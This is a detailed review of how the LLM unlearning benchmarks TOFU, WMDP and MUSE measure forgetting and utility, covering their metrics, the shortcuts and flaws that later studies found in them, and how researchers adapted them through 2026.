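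TOFU reports that the untouched base model was indistinguishable from the retain models, as expected, since none of them had learned the forgotten authors. At the 0.05 threshold, however, this holds only on the 1% split, where p was 0.17. On the 5% split p was 0.03, and on the 10% split it was 0.003. Training on 180 invented authors had evidently changed how Llama ranked answers about the other 20.

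Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing random words may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, match the retain model's truth ratios and so earn a high forget quality. In their own check, however, a model with random weights failed badly, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split. This is probably because its ratios are all close to 1, while the retain model's are spread out. For the same reason, a ratio near 1 is an unsafe target. Some broken models may still pass, and TOFU relies on its utility score to detect them.

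### Model utility

Model utility combines nine numbers, three scores for each of the three control sets. The first score is ROUGE-L recall. The second is the probability of the correct answer, measured per token for the invented authors and as a share of the total probability of several answer options for real authors and world facts. The third is max(0, 1 − R), where R is the truth ratio, so that higher is better.

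The nine scores s₁ to s₉ go into a harmonic mean:

model utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉).

One very bad score among good ones lowers the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81, but the harmonic mean is 0.48. If the ninth drops to 0.01, the harmonic mean falls to 0.08.

Maini and colleagues plot forget quality against model utility instead of combining them into one score. A good method should raise forget quality towards that of the retain model without lowering utility. None of the four simple methods they tried did so. With two authors to forget, utility held up, but forget quality never reached 0.05, even though this split is the easiest to pass. With more authors, some models reached a high forget quality but had become useless. When asked about one author's future plans, a model began a sentence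 about a successful series and then repeated the word "running".

Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% split. That split has only 40 questions, so the unlearned model could still differ modestly from the retain model, but the score was far higher than any in the original paper. Lizzo and Heck reviewed published results in January 2026 and found that the older methods consistently stayed below even a threshold of 0.1.

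### Asking about two authors at once

Every TOFU question concerns a single author, who is in either the forget set or the retain set. A method can therefore do well by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart. Thaker and colleagues tested this by joining two TOFU questions into one prompt. One of their examples asks for the names of two authors, one born in Astana, who should be forgotten, and one born in Accra, who should be kept. The responses were as follows.

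| Model | Author to forget (Nikolai Abilov) | Author to keep (Adwoa Ampomah) |
|---|---|---|
| Retain model | No name, and a wrong genre | Correct |
| Unlearned by preference optimisation | Refusal | Refusal |
| Unlearned with ECO | Correct | Correct |

Preference optimisation, one of TOFU's four baseline methods, trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know" to the forget questions. ECO leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material, then scrambles the model's internal representation of those questions. Neither method could treat the two halves of the prompt differently.

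Thaker and colleagues then used the 10% split to measure how well the models answered retained questions, both alone and paired with forget questions. Preference optimisation and ECO scored high on retained questions alone but considerably lower on the pairs, mostly because the models refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the forgotten answers, scored about the same in both settings, though its overall score was lower.

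The steady score for gradient ascent and the retain model's answer in the example are evidence against the explanation that any double question could confuse these models because they had trained on single questions. A fuller test would also have measured the retain model on every pair, and paired retained questions with each other.

Benchmark writers can easily add mixed questions by joining existing ones, which takes no new facts. People do ask about several things at once, and a user who wants to compare two authors should not lose the answer about one because the other has asked to be forgotten. Without mixed questions, a method that only sorts questions gets the same credit as one that removes facts.

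### A search for names

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a program that does no unlearning can get an almost perfect score. The program is a filter that searches the question and the model's response for the full name of any author in the forget set. If it finds one, it replaces the response with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

| Split | Forget questions refused | Retained questions answered correctly |
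|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.997 | 1.0 |

The one failure was a pair that contained only the author's surname. The filter changed nothing on real authors and world facts, because the invented names never occur there.

The filter works because Maini and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write self-contained answers and to include the author's full name in each question. That is sensible for producing clean training data, but it put the same marker on nearly every item in the forget set. A curator can remove the shortcut by writing some questions that identify a person by surname, book title or description, with answers that don't repeat the name.

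The table counts refusals, whereas TOFU's own measure of forgetting, forget quality, compares truth ratios, so the table doesn't show that the filter beats that measure. Truth ratios are undefined for the filtered system because any answer containing the author's name has a probability of zero, right or wrong, which makes the ratio zero divided by zero. The filter is a warning mainly to people who use TOFU's questions with a simpler score, such as the share of forget questions that the model no longer answers.

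A filter may be adequate for a company that controls access to its model. But the facts remain in the weights, and real unlearning requests seldom involve a name that has only one spelling and belongs to only one person.

### Learning about authors by studying others

Facts about one invented author should reveal nothing about another. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Three of them, including Feng, had also worked on TOFU. They made a multiple-choice version, TOFU-MCQ, with ten questions about each author, 2,000 in all. They then trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on questions about authors not covered in that training.

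The training raised accuracy significantly, which it should not have done if the invented authors were independent of one another. Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns across the whole collection that let a model guess facts it was never given.

The way the invented authors were created may explain some of these patterns. GPT-4 chose each name to fit a birthplace, so a model that has learned this connection can predict that someone called Al-Kuwaiti comes from Kuwait. Part of the gain may also come from Phi-1.5, a small base model, learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Training another copy on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject would show how much of the improvement is due to the format.

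Under either explanation, brief training on retained data would somewhat raise TOFU-MCQ accuracy on the forgotten authors, even in a model that had never known them. This is a problem for relearning tests, a popular way to check whether unlearning is only superficial. In these tests, a researcher briefly trains the unlearned model on retained data and, if the forgotten answers come back, usually concludes that the model had kept the knowledge.

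A researcher can use the retain model as a control, because it was trained on the same retained authors and so had the chance to learn the same patterns. If it is given the same brief extra training, its improvement shows how much comes from guessing and format, and only a larger improvement in the unlearned model points to surviving knowledge. The odd result for the untouched base model is consistent with this. The base model was trained on neither the forgotten authors nor the other 180, which made it a poorer reference than the retain model.

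Invented facts can still depend on one another. A builder can measure this dependence before releasing a benchmark by training a model on half of the invented people and testing it on the other half.

### Why critics still recommend this kind of data

Despite their experimental results, Thaker and colleagues recommend fine-tuning data like TOFU's, because it makes it possible to train a real retain model. Retraining also takes little compute, which makes membership inference more practical, since the better versions of that test need additional trained models.

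Their criticisms support this. The paired prompts and the name search exploit the way TOFU's questions are written, and anyone can add questions about the same 200 authors, which is much easier than supplying a missing retain model. Thaker and colleagues ask for several question formats and a held-out set in formats that developers have not seen, because TOFU tests models on the questions used in training and on variations of them.

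### How researchers use and amend TOFU in 2026

Some papers still use TOFU almost as published. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports the original forget quality and model utility on Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, though it adds general text from WikiText to the retain set. *Co-LMLM* (2026) applies the 5% split to a language model that looks up facts in an external database. Forgetting an author there means deleting that author's entries from the database, without changing the model's weights. TOFU allows this because it specifies which facts to remove but doesn't prescribe a method.

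The default choice of authors to forget also seems reasonable. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) estimates how hard each TOFU question is to unlearn and finds that the standard forget questions cover the full range of difficulty, in much the same proportions as the whole dataset.

*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes all 4,000 TOFU pairs the forget set and protects 22,000 general instructions instead. This removes the closest control, because no invented authors are left to keep. The scores would not penalize a method that damages everything resembling an author biography, and they measure a different task from scores on the usual splits.

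The measures have drifted too. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses a later variant of the truth ratio from the OpenUnlearning code base and adds GPT-4o as a judge of the written answers. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, go further. They paraphrase each forget question, ask it both with and without some retained questions and answers placed in front, and have GPT-5.4-mini grade every response. The worst result counts. If J is the average of these worst-case grades, their score is

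forget quality = max(0, 1 − J after unlearning / J before unlearning).

A fall from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, gives a forget quality of 78%. Subtracting the relative loss on retained questions gives a single figure for the trade-off.

This version catches a method that has suppressed only one wording of a fact, which the original questions could miss. But although it shares a name with the 2024 measure, it rewards something different. The original is highest when the unlearned model resembles the retain model, while the new one is highest when no response earns any credit. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, and a retain model that sometimes guesses correctly would probably score less. One round of final evaluation also cost about $180 in judge fees, so Yüce and colleagues tuned their methods with a cheaper measure and used the judge only at the end.

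*Forget What Comes Next* tests each unlearning method at many settings and plots the full curve of forgetting against utility, with the retain model's ROUGE score as the target for forgetting. Most papers report only one version of each unlearned model, although a stronger or weaker setting would have given a different balance between the two.

The curves revealed a weakness in the model utility metric. Two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, scored higher than the original model. Both fine-tune on the retained answers during unlearning, and some of those answers are in the utility test. The paper therefore counts anything above the original model's utility as 100%. Testing on retained authors left out of the unlearning data would address the overlap more directly, and would also show whether the model keeps its knowledge of authors it was not fine-tuned on during unlearning.

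TOFU also doesn't test whether the model keeps other facts about the person it is forgetting, which would be a closer control than facts about another author. Maini and colleagues left this out on purpose, since nobody yet knew how to make a model forget a whole person reliably. *Forget What Comes Next* adds this control with a separate set of 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university subject. The model must forget the occupations of 256 of them and keep their subjects. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy on occupations was close to guessing, as intended, but accuracy on subjects had fallen from 99% to 19%. The paper's own method kept accuracy on subjects at 97%.

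## WMDP: multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge

Invented facts like those in TOFU are unsuitable for testing the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, because the concern is what a model has already learned from real papers, code and websites. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses questions about real knowledge and no retain model. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A successful unlearning method should lower accuracy on these questions to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while leaving accuracy on the general exam MMLU unchanged.

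### Writing and counting the questions

Academics and technical consultants in the three fields started from threat models, here descriptions of the stages an attacker would have to go through. In cybersecurity, for example, the stages run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The experts wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The questions concentrate on knowledge that is mainly useful for attacks, because a model that had forgotten biosafety rules, for instance, would be less useful to the people who prevent accidents.

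The work cost more than $200,000, or around $50 a question.

WMDP contains 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. This breakdown appears in one preprint version of the paper, but the abstract of that version gives a total of 4,157, as does the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The version that Li and colleagues published at a conference in July 2024 gives 3,668, as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the entry in a British government library of AI tests. The larger number presumably describes the first release.

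More than 60% of the cybersecurity questions are about finding software weaknesses and building exploits for them. Many of these require the model to read code or network traffic, which is closer to using a skill than recalling a fact. It is less clear what an unlearning method would have to delete to remove a skill than to remove a fact.

### Stand-ins for knowledge too dangerous to publish

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science that every model should keep, and the highest is information that could directly help someone build a weapon. WMDP's questions cover the level in between, because a test of the most dangerous knowledge would have to contain some of it, and publishing that test would help the people it was meant to stop.

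The questions at this middle level relate to the top level in three ways. Some cover a precursor, such as research that someone would have to master first. Others are neighbours, which are less sensitive questions on a topic where some questions are too sensitive to print. The rest cover a component, one of several parts that an attacker would have to combine. The hope is that a method that removes knowledge at the middle level will also remove it at the top level.

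Experts also screened the questions for sensitive information and discarded any that a specialist flagged. Two further specialists checked each biology and chemistry question solely for such information. Lawyers then helped check the collection against US export controls.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to test the proxy idea. They unlearned the hazardous material from the chat model Zephyr-7B with RMU, a method they had developed for the paper. The model's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that the public questions are a fair substitute, though it comes from one model, one method and one subject. The private questions also came from the same writers in the same format, so anything about the format that helps a model guess would help on both sets.

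Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, in their view, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. Most of the later criticism concerns their reading of low scores, which can have causes other than missing knowledge.

### Forget data and control subjects

WMDP provides forget data separate from the test questions. For biology, these data include the research papers that the experts used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, they are passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model rated as highly relevant. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

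The main control task is MMLU. Li and colleagues report the overall score and separate scores for four subjects close to the unlearned material: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. The table gives Zephyr-7B's percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
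| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

These percentages include lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4.

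Solving for k suggests that the original Zephyr knew about 52% of the biology answers but only 25% of the cybersecurity answers. It therefore had little cybersecurity knowledge to remove, and its accuracy on those questions was only 19 points above pure guessing.

As with TOFU, unlearning did the most damage to knowledge close to the forgotten material. Accuracy fell to chance on virology and by 20 points on computer security, but the overall MMLU score barely changed. If all 57 subjects counted equally, those two losses would lower the average by only 0.8 points. A benchmark that uses a broad exam as its control should therefore report the subjects closest to the forgotten material separately, as Li and colleagues did.

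Chemistry was also a useful control. Its questions have the same style and the same kind of authors as the other two sets, but no one tried to remove the subject. A method that merely damaged the model's handling of WMDP-style questions would have lowered the chemistry score too. RMU left that score unchanged, while three older methods reduced it to between 33.8% and 41.4%.

Li and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4 grades the answers. Zephyr scored 7.33 before unlearning and 7.10 after RMU. After SCRUB, one of the older methods, it scored 1.43 on MT-Bench but 51.2% on MMLU, so multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed how little of its ability to hold a conversation was left.

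Researchers have not settled which subjects are legitimate controls. Li and colleagues describe the loss of introductory virology as a failure of precision. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to keep hazardous biology out of a model from the start, leaves virology out of its controls because the subject overlaps too much with WMDP's biology questions. It reports one score for the 53 MMLU subjects with no biology and another for high-school and college biology. Under this scheme, RMU's collapse in virology would not have counted against it.

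### One wrong option

Thaker and colleagues used the swapped-option experiment to test whether the control questions missed damage to the unlearned model. MMLU questions about history or chemistry rarely contain words from the forget data, so the score might not reflect damage connected with those words.

The researchers replaced one wrong option, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2". A question about Norway might then look like this: "In which city is the Bryggen wharf? (A) Bergen (B) Oslo (C) SARS-CoV-2 (D) Trondheim." They left out 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT" because "SARS-CoV-2" might have become a correct answer to them.

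The change should make questions slightly easier. If a question asks for a Norwegian city, for example, anyone can rule out a virus, and a guess among the other three options has a one-in-three chance of being right instead of one in four. The original Zephyr generally improved, but the version unlearned with RMU lost nearly 30 points in college biology and about 28 across MMLU, which left its accuracy close to that of random guessing.

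The way RMU works suggests why. Write h(t) for the model's internal activations at one layer when it processes the token t. RMU chooses a random direction u and a scale c, and then trains the model to minimise

average over forget tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖².

The first part pushes the activations for the forget texts towards a fixed meaningless vector. The second part, with weight α, keeps the activations for the retain texts where they were. The first part applies to every token in the biology papers, including harmless ones such as the name of a well-known virus. Only the retain data can protect such a name, and Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles from 2016. SARS-CoV-2 was named in 2020, so the retain data could not have protected its name.

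Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better with WikiText, whose content differs more from the forget data. Using WikiText may therefore have contributed to this weakness, even though it improved the benchmark score.

Thaker and colleagues also tested a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training to make the unlearning harder to undo. On the swapped questions, this version scored below chance in every category they tested, so it was probably choosing the inserted option, which is always wrong, more often than chance.

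The experiment would be stronger with a second odd term that has nothing to do with the forget data, such as the name of a car part. Without one, it remains possible that RMU makes a model easier to confuse in general.

Many harmless questions mention this virus, such as those about school closures or the price of masks, even though few people would ask one that lists it as an answer option alongside Norwegian cities. A model that answers badly when the name appears would be of little use for these harmless questions. Thaker and colleagues released their altered questions, so researchers can run them as an extra control on both the original and the unlearned model.

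### The header above the questions

Another shortcut came from the software that researchers use to run the tests. It prints a header above every question that introduces multiple-choice questions and names their subject. The subject name was generally something like "college biology" for the MMLU controls, but it never contained the word "college" for the WMDP questions.

ECO, which scrambles a question if a classifier identifies it as being about forgotten material, relied on this difference. In the first version of the ECO paper, the developers trained the classifier on the benchmark's own questions instead of the separate forget data. The classifier separated forget questions from control questions perfectly, but when Thaker and colleagues removed the header, its accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

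ECO's developers may not have noticed what the classifier had learned. Nobody could have told from the score alone, because a classifier that recognises dangerous biology and one that looks for the word "college" would get the same result. People who ask a chatbot dangerous questions don't put a header before them, so a classifier that relies on the header might miss those questions.

Giving every question the same neutral header would remove this clue but not the underlying problem. Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on WMDP's forget data, and it did no better than chance at sorting the test questions, probably because scraped articles look so unlike multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the test questions instead and blocked whatever it flagged in the other half. This reduced biology accuracy to 31.7%, about the same as RMU, while virology accuracy stayed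 at 49.4%. It was less effective on cybersecurity, where accuracy was 39.8%.

So a developer can score higher on the benchmark by looking at the test questions than by using the data provided. The classifier could still be useful, since a company could train one on real questions from its users. But only a held-out set in an unseen format could show whether the classifier works. Thaker and colleagues also want such a set for TOFU.

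### Letters, answer texts and free writing

A multiple-choice question seems to have an obvious score, but there are several ways to decide which option a model has chosen. Feng and colleagues compared them. The first rule, which Li and colleagues use, is to show the model the question and all four options, then take the letter to which it gives the highest probability as the next token:

chosen letter = the ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(ℓ | question and options).

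The second rule does not show the options. It measures how probable each answer's text is after the question, averaged over the length of the answer:

chosen answer = the aᵢ with the highest (1/|aᵢ|) · log P(aᵢ | question),

where |aᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer. The division serves the same purpose as the exponent in TOFU's truth ratio.

The two rules can give different results for the same model. Suppose an unlearned model gives these probabilities for the question "Where was Tilda Marrow born?", whose correct answer is Bergen.

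| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the answer | Probability of the text | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. London | 0.40 | 1 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| B. Bergen | 0.15 | 2 | 0.04 | −1.61 |
| C. Oslo | 0.25 | 1 | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| D. Turin | 0.20 | 1 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The letter rule picks London, so the benchmark would record the fact as forgotten, whereas the text rule picks Bergen and would record it as known. That Bergen result depends on averaging over tokens. London's text is more probable as a whole, but Bergen has two tokens, and the second is easy to predict after the first, which raises its average. If the model writes freely, it might name neither city and say that Marrow grew up in a small village.

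Feng and colleagues found disagreements of this kind between whole methods. They compared the original Zephyr with copies unlearned with RMU and with NPO, which trains a model away from its original answers. Using the first 100 questions from the WMDP subjects, they measured how easily each model could be made to give the correct answer, a stricter test than ordinary accuracy.

| What counts as the correct answer | RMU compared with the original | NPO compared with the original |
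|---|---|---|
| The correct letter beats the other three letters | Slightly less often | Slightly less often |
| The correct letter beats every other token | Much less often | Much less often |
| The model writes out the correct answer | Less often on biology and cybersecurity | Usually more often |

The two methods are about equal by the first measure, but by the last, RMU helps and NPO tends to be worse than doing nothing. Attempts to recover removed knowledge also look far more successful when the model only has to pick a letter than when it has to write out the answer.

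The letter rule picks whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so it always produces an answer, even when all four probabilities are tiny and the model's most likely continuation is gibberish. This prevents a method from scoring zero by making the model refuse, but it also hides whether the model would have given an answer without the rule.

None of the rules suits every purpose. Letter scoring takes few resources, and no one has to produce or grade free text about dangerous subjects. But people who want dangerous information will ask for text, so a method that succeeds only under the letter rule does little for safety. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several formats and reporting the leakage in each.

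### Questions that need no question

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether a model can pick the correct option without the knowledge that WMDP is supposed to test. On the biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gives an accuracy of 46%. By the guessing formula above, a person who did this would appear to know 28% of the material. As in school exams, the correct answer is probably often the longest because the expert who writes it adds the qualifications that make it true, while the wrong answers don't need any.

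They then showed three language models the four options without the question, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Prior exposure to the benchmark does not seem to explain these scores, because the top scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP's release. All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

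They used the subset to test models with 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch to study prevention rather than unlearning. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The weaker one used a classifier to recheck some of those documents and restored the harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

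| Training data | 405 questions answerable from the options | 868 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models answered about half of the shortcut questions correctly, even though their training data contained little or no hazardous text. Models can therefore answer some of these questions without the target knowledge, so the robust subset is a better measure of that knowledge.

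However, the 405 questions still had some value. The strong filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, and on the others by only about 9. A question that a model can answer from the options alone may still require knowledge. If the four options were statements such as "Bergen is in Norway" and "Bergen is in Peru", a reader who knew some geography could choose correctly without seeing the question. By removing every question that three capable models could answer from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues probably removed some that measured biology quite well, along with those that could be answered by comparing the lengths of the options.

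Their other fix was a fill-in version of the test, which scores each answer's text separately with the length-averaged rule, so the model is never shown the options together and can't compare them. They excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice, which left 1,076. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains an existing model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. The ranking again depended on the version of the test, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly ahead on the fill-in version.

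They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because the filter had removed multiple-choice examples. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so lack of practice with the format did not explain the gap between them. Few unlearning papers include a check like this, although unlearning may affect how a model handles the format as well as what it knows.

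The filtered models also come close to being the retain model that WMDP has always lacked. They are the right kind for hazardous knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a whole topic instead of a list of documents. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000, more than twice the minimum cost that Li and colleagues report for the questions.

On the full set of biology questions, the filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%. If a model that has hardly read about the subject can score this much by using clues in the options, then 25% is the wrong target, and Zephyr's 31.2% after RMU is lower than ignorance alone would explain. The comparison is rough because Zephyr is a different model and knew more to begin with. But it suggests that RMU also impaired Zephyr's ability to reason about the options, at least on this topic, which would fit Zephyr's collapse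 on the swapped questions.

Researchers still use the original format. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, with WikiText as the retain data. It counts lower WMDP accuracy as better forgetting and ranks the UUE method above RMU partly for that reason. A further drop in accuracy is not evidence of better unlearning once the score is below that of a model that never learned the subject.

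## MUSE: news and books that overlap with what must be kept

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), short for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, provides a retain model for real text. WMDP has no retain model, and TOFU has one only because its facts are invented. MUSE simulates a request from a publisher or novelist to remove their work from a model, using one collection of news and one of books.

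### Text the base model had not read

Lee and colleagues paired each collection with a base model that had not been trained on it. They paired BBC news articles from after August 2023 with Llama-2-7B, which Meta had released earlier, and the Harry Potter novels with ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include them. They could then obtain a retain model with as little compute as in TOFU.

| Portion | News | Books |
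|---|---|---|
| Forget set | BBC articles, 0.8 million tokens | Harry Potter novels, 1.1 million |
| Retain set for testing | Other BBC articles, 1.6 million | Harry Potter fan wiki, 0.5 million |
| Retain set for use during unlearning | Other BBC articles, 1.6 million | Other fan wiki pages, 0.2 million |
| Held-out set, never used in training | Other BBC articles, 2.0 million | Other text from the novels, 0.6 million |

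Having two retain sets prevents the overlap between unlearning data and utility test that later turned up in TOFU.

To create the questions, Lee and colleagues cut the text into 2,048-token excerpts and had GPT-4o write a question about a randomly chosen excerpt. The answer had to be a short phrase copied exactly from that excerpt. One question asks what share of Israel's arms imports came from the US between 2019 and 2023 (69%). The instructions ruled out questions answerable from common knowledge, but the process included no check for whether the retain set also contained the answer.

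### The six criteria

The first three criteria reflect what the owner of the data would want, and the others what the company running the model would want.

1. **Verbatim memory.** The model continues a passage from the forget set, and the score is the ROUGE-L overlap with the real continuation.
2. **Factual memory.** The model answers questions about the forget set, again scored by ROUGE.
3. **Privacy leakage.** A membership inference test looks for traces of the forget set.
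4. **Utility.** The model answers questions about the retain set.
5. **Many deletions at once.** The news forget set grows from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens.
6. **Deletions in sequence.** The model goes through four rounds of unlearning, each with a different 0.8 million tokens of news.

The last criterion matters because a company can't save up requests indefinitely. If it has 30 days to comply with each request and a second arrives 31 days after the first, it has to run unlearning twice.

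### Why too much forgetting also leaks

The membership inference test that Lee and colleagues chose, Min-K% Prob, judges how familiar a passage is by how well the model predicts its least likely tokens. They used it to compare the forget set with the held-out set. Their AUC is the chance that a random forget passage looks *less* familiar to the model than a random held-out passage, so a model that remembers the whole forget set scores close to 0. The measure is

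privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retain model) / AUC of the retain model.

On the news, the retain model's AUC was 0.47. The table shows what three possible AUCs would mean.

| AUC of the unlearned model | Calculation | Privacy leakage | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | (0.00 − 0.47) / 0.47 | −100% | The forget set is still familiar |
| 0.47 | (0.47 − 0.47) / 0.47 | 0% | Same as the retain model |
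| 0.98 | (0.98 − 0.47) / 0.47 | +109% | The forget set is abnormally unfamiliar |

The last model has forgotten too much. Someone who ran it on many BBC articles would find that it assigns a few of them much lower probability than articles it was never trained on, and could conclude that somebody had asked to have those few removed. If the deleted texts were patient records, that alone might reveal who had been treated for a disease.

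Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and +5%, which here means an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.49. A model with an AUC of exactly 0.5 would score +6% and fail, even though the test would then do no better than chance. The band is rather narrow for a statistic estimated from a sample.

A score near zero also reflects only one attack. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, point out that each new privacy attack on unlearned models appears to beat earlier ones, but the attacks are tested under different experimental settings. This makes it hard to say which attack a benchmark should include.

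### What the 2024 tests found

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. Six were versions of gradient ascent and NPO, each run alone, with continued training on retained text, and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. The other two were a version of the Who's Harry Potter method and the task vector method, which involves training a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracting the resulting change in the weights. These are some of the results on the news.

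| Model | Verbatim memory | Factual memory | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retain model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO with penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
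| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | +109.6% | 28.3 |

No method came close to the retain model on all four measures. Task vectors had almost no effect. After NPO with retain training, the model almost stopped reciting the articles but still answered many questions about them, so it would have passed a test of verbatim memory alone.

Plain gradient ascent got the best privacy score, but it had destroyed the model. If a model assigns every passage the same low probability, its outputs can't show which passages it was trained on, so privacy leakage means little unless utility is reported with it.

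On the books data, the target model's utility was 66.9 and the retain model's was 74.5. Lee and colleagues measure utility loss relative to the retain model, so a method that left the target model unchanged would appear to reduce utility by 10%.

For the last two criteria, MUSE tested gradient ascent, NPO and their protected versions. Utility tended to fall as the forget set grew and with each further round of deletion. The paper concluded that the methods of the time were not ready for real use.

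### A fact in both sets

Suppose a newspaper profile in the forget set and an encyclopedia entry in the retain set both state that the invented botanist Tilda Marrow was born in Bergen. A retain model was trained on the encyclopedia entry, so it will answer "Bergen" when asked for her birthplace. By the usual definition of unlearning, the unlearned model should also answer "Bergen", and lose only the profile's wording and any facts that appeared only there.

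That outcome is sensible if the newspaper objects to the copying of its articles. If Marrow herself wants her birthplace removed, the outcome is wrong, but the mistake is in the forget set, which should have included the encyclopedia entry. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the same knowledge.

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how common such facts are in MUSE. They used a purpose-built language model to turn the text into triples, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School", and looked for triples that occurred in both the forget set and the retain set.

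| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found in the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Of these, also in the retain set | 7,851 (31.7%) | 13,869 (33.7%) |
| Facts touched by MUSE's questions | 193 | 2,922 |
| Of these, only in the forget set | 102 | 473 |

These figures are rough. The search counted only exact matches, so it missed facts worded differently in the two sets. Jiang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 76% of the news triples and 61% of the book triples were accurate. They also counted a fact as touched if a question mentioned both of the things the fact connects, so one question about Harry and Hogwarts would count for every fact linking the two. The steep fall for the books in the last row therefore does not mean that five-sixths of the questions test knowledge of shared facts.

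The overlap affects the scores, though. Jiang and colleagues generated 126,224 questions about the news forget set, and 69,609 remained after they removed those about shared facts. A model unlearned with gradient ascent and the penalty gave 13,298 fully correct answers to the larger set and 3,702 to the smaller one. It therefore answered 17% of the questions about shared facts fully correctly, and 5% of the others. A benchmark that counts all of these answers as failures penalises the model mostly for facts it was supposed to keep.

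Jiang and colleagues also stress that their questions exposed thousands of remembered facts, while MUSE's exposed a few dozen. But they asked roughly 700 times as many questions (MUSE has 100 per collection), and even the target model answered only 7% of their questions fully correctly. Their comparison leaves out the retain model, so it is unclear how many of the 3,702 answers show failed unlearning and how many are lucky or reasonable guesses.

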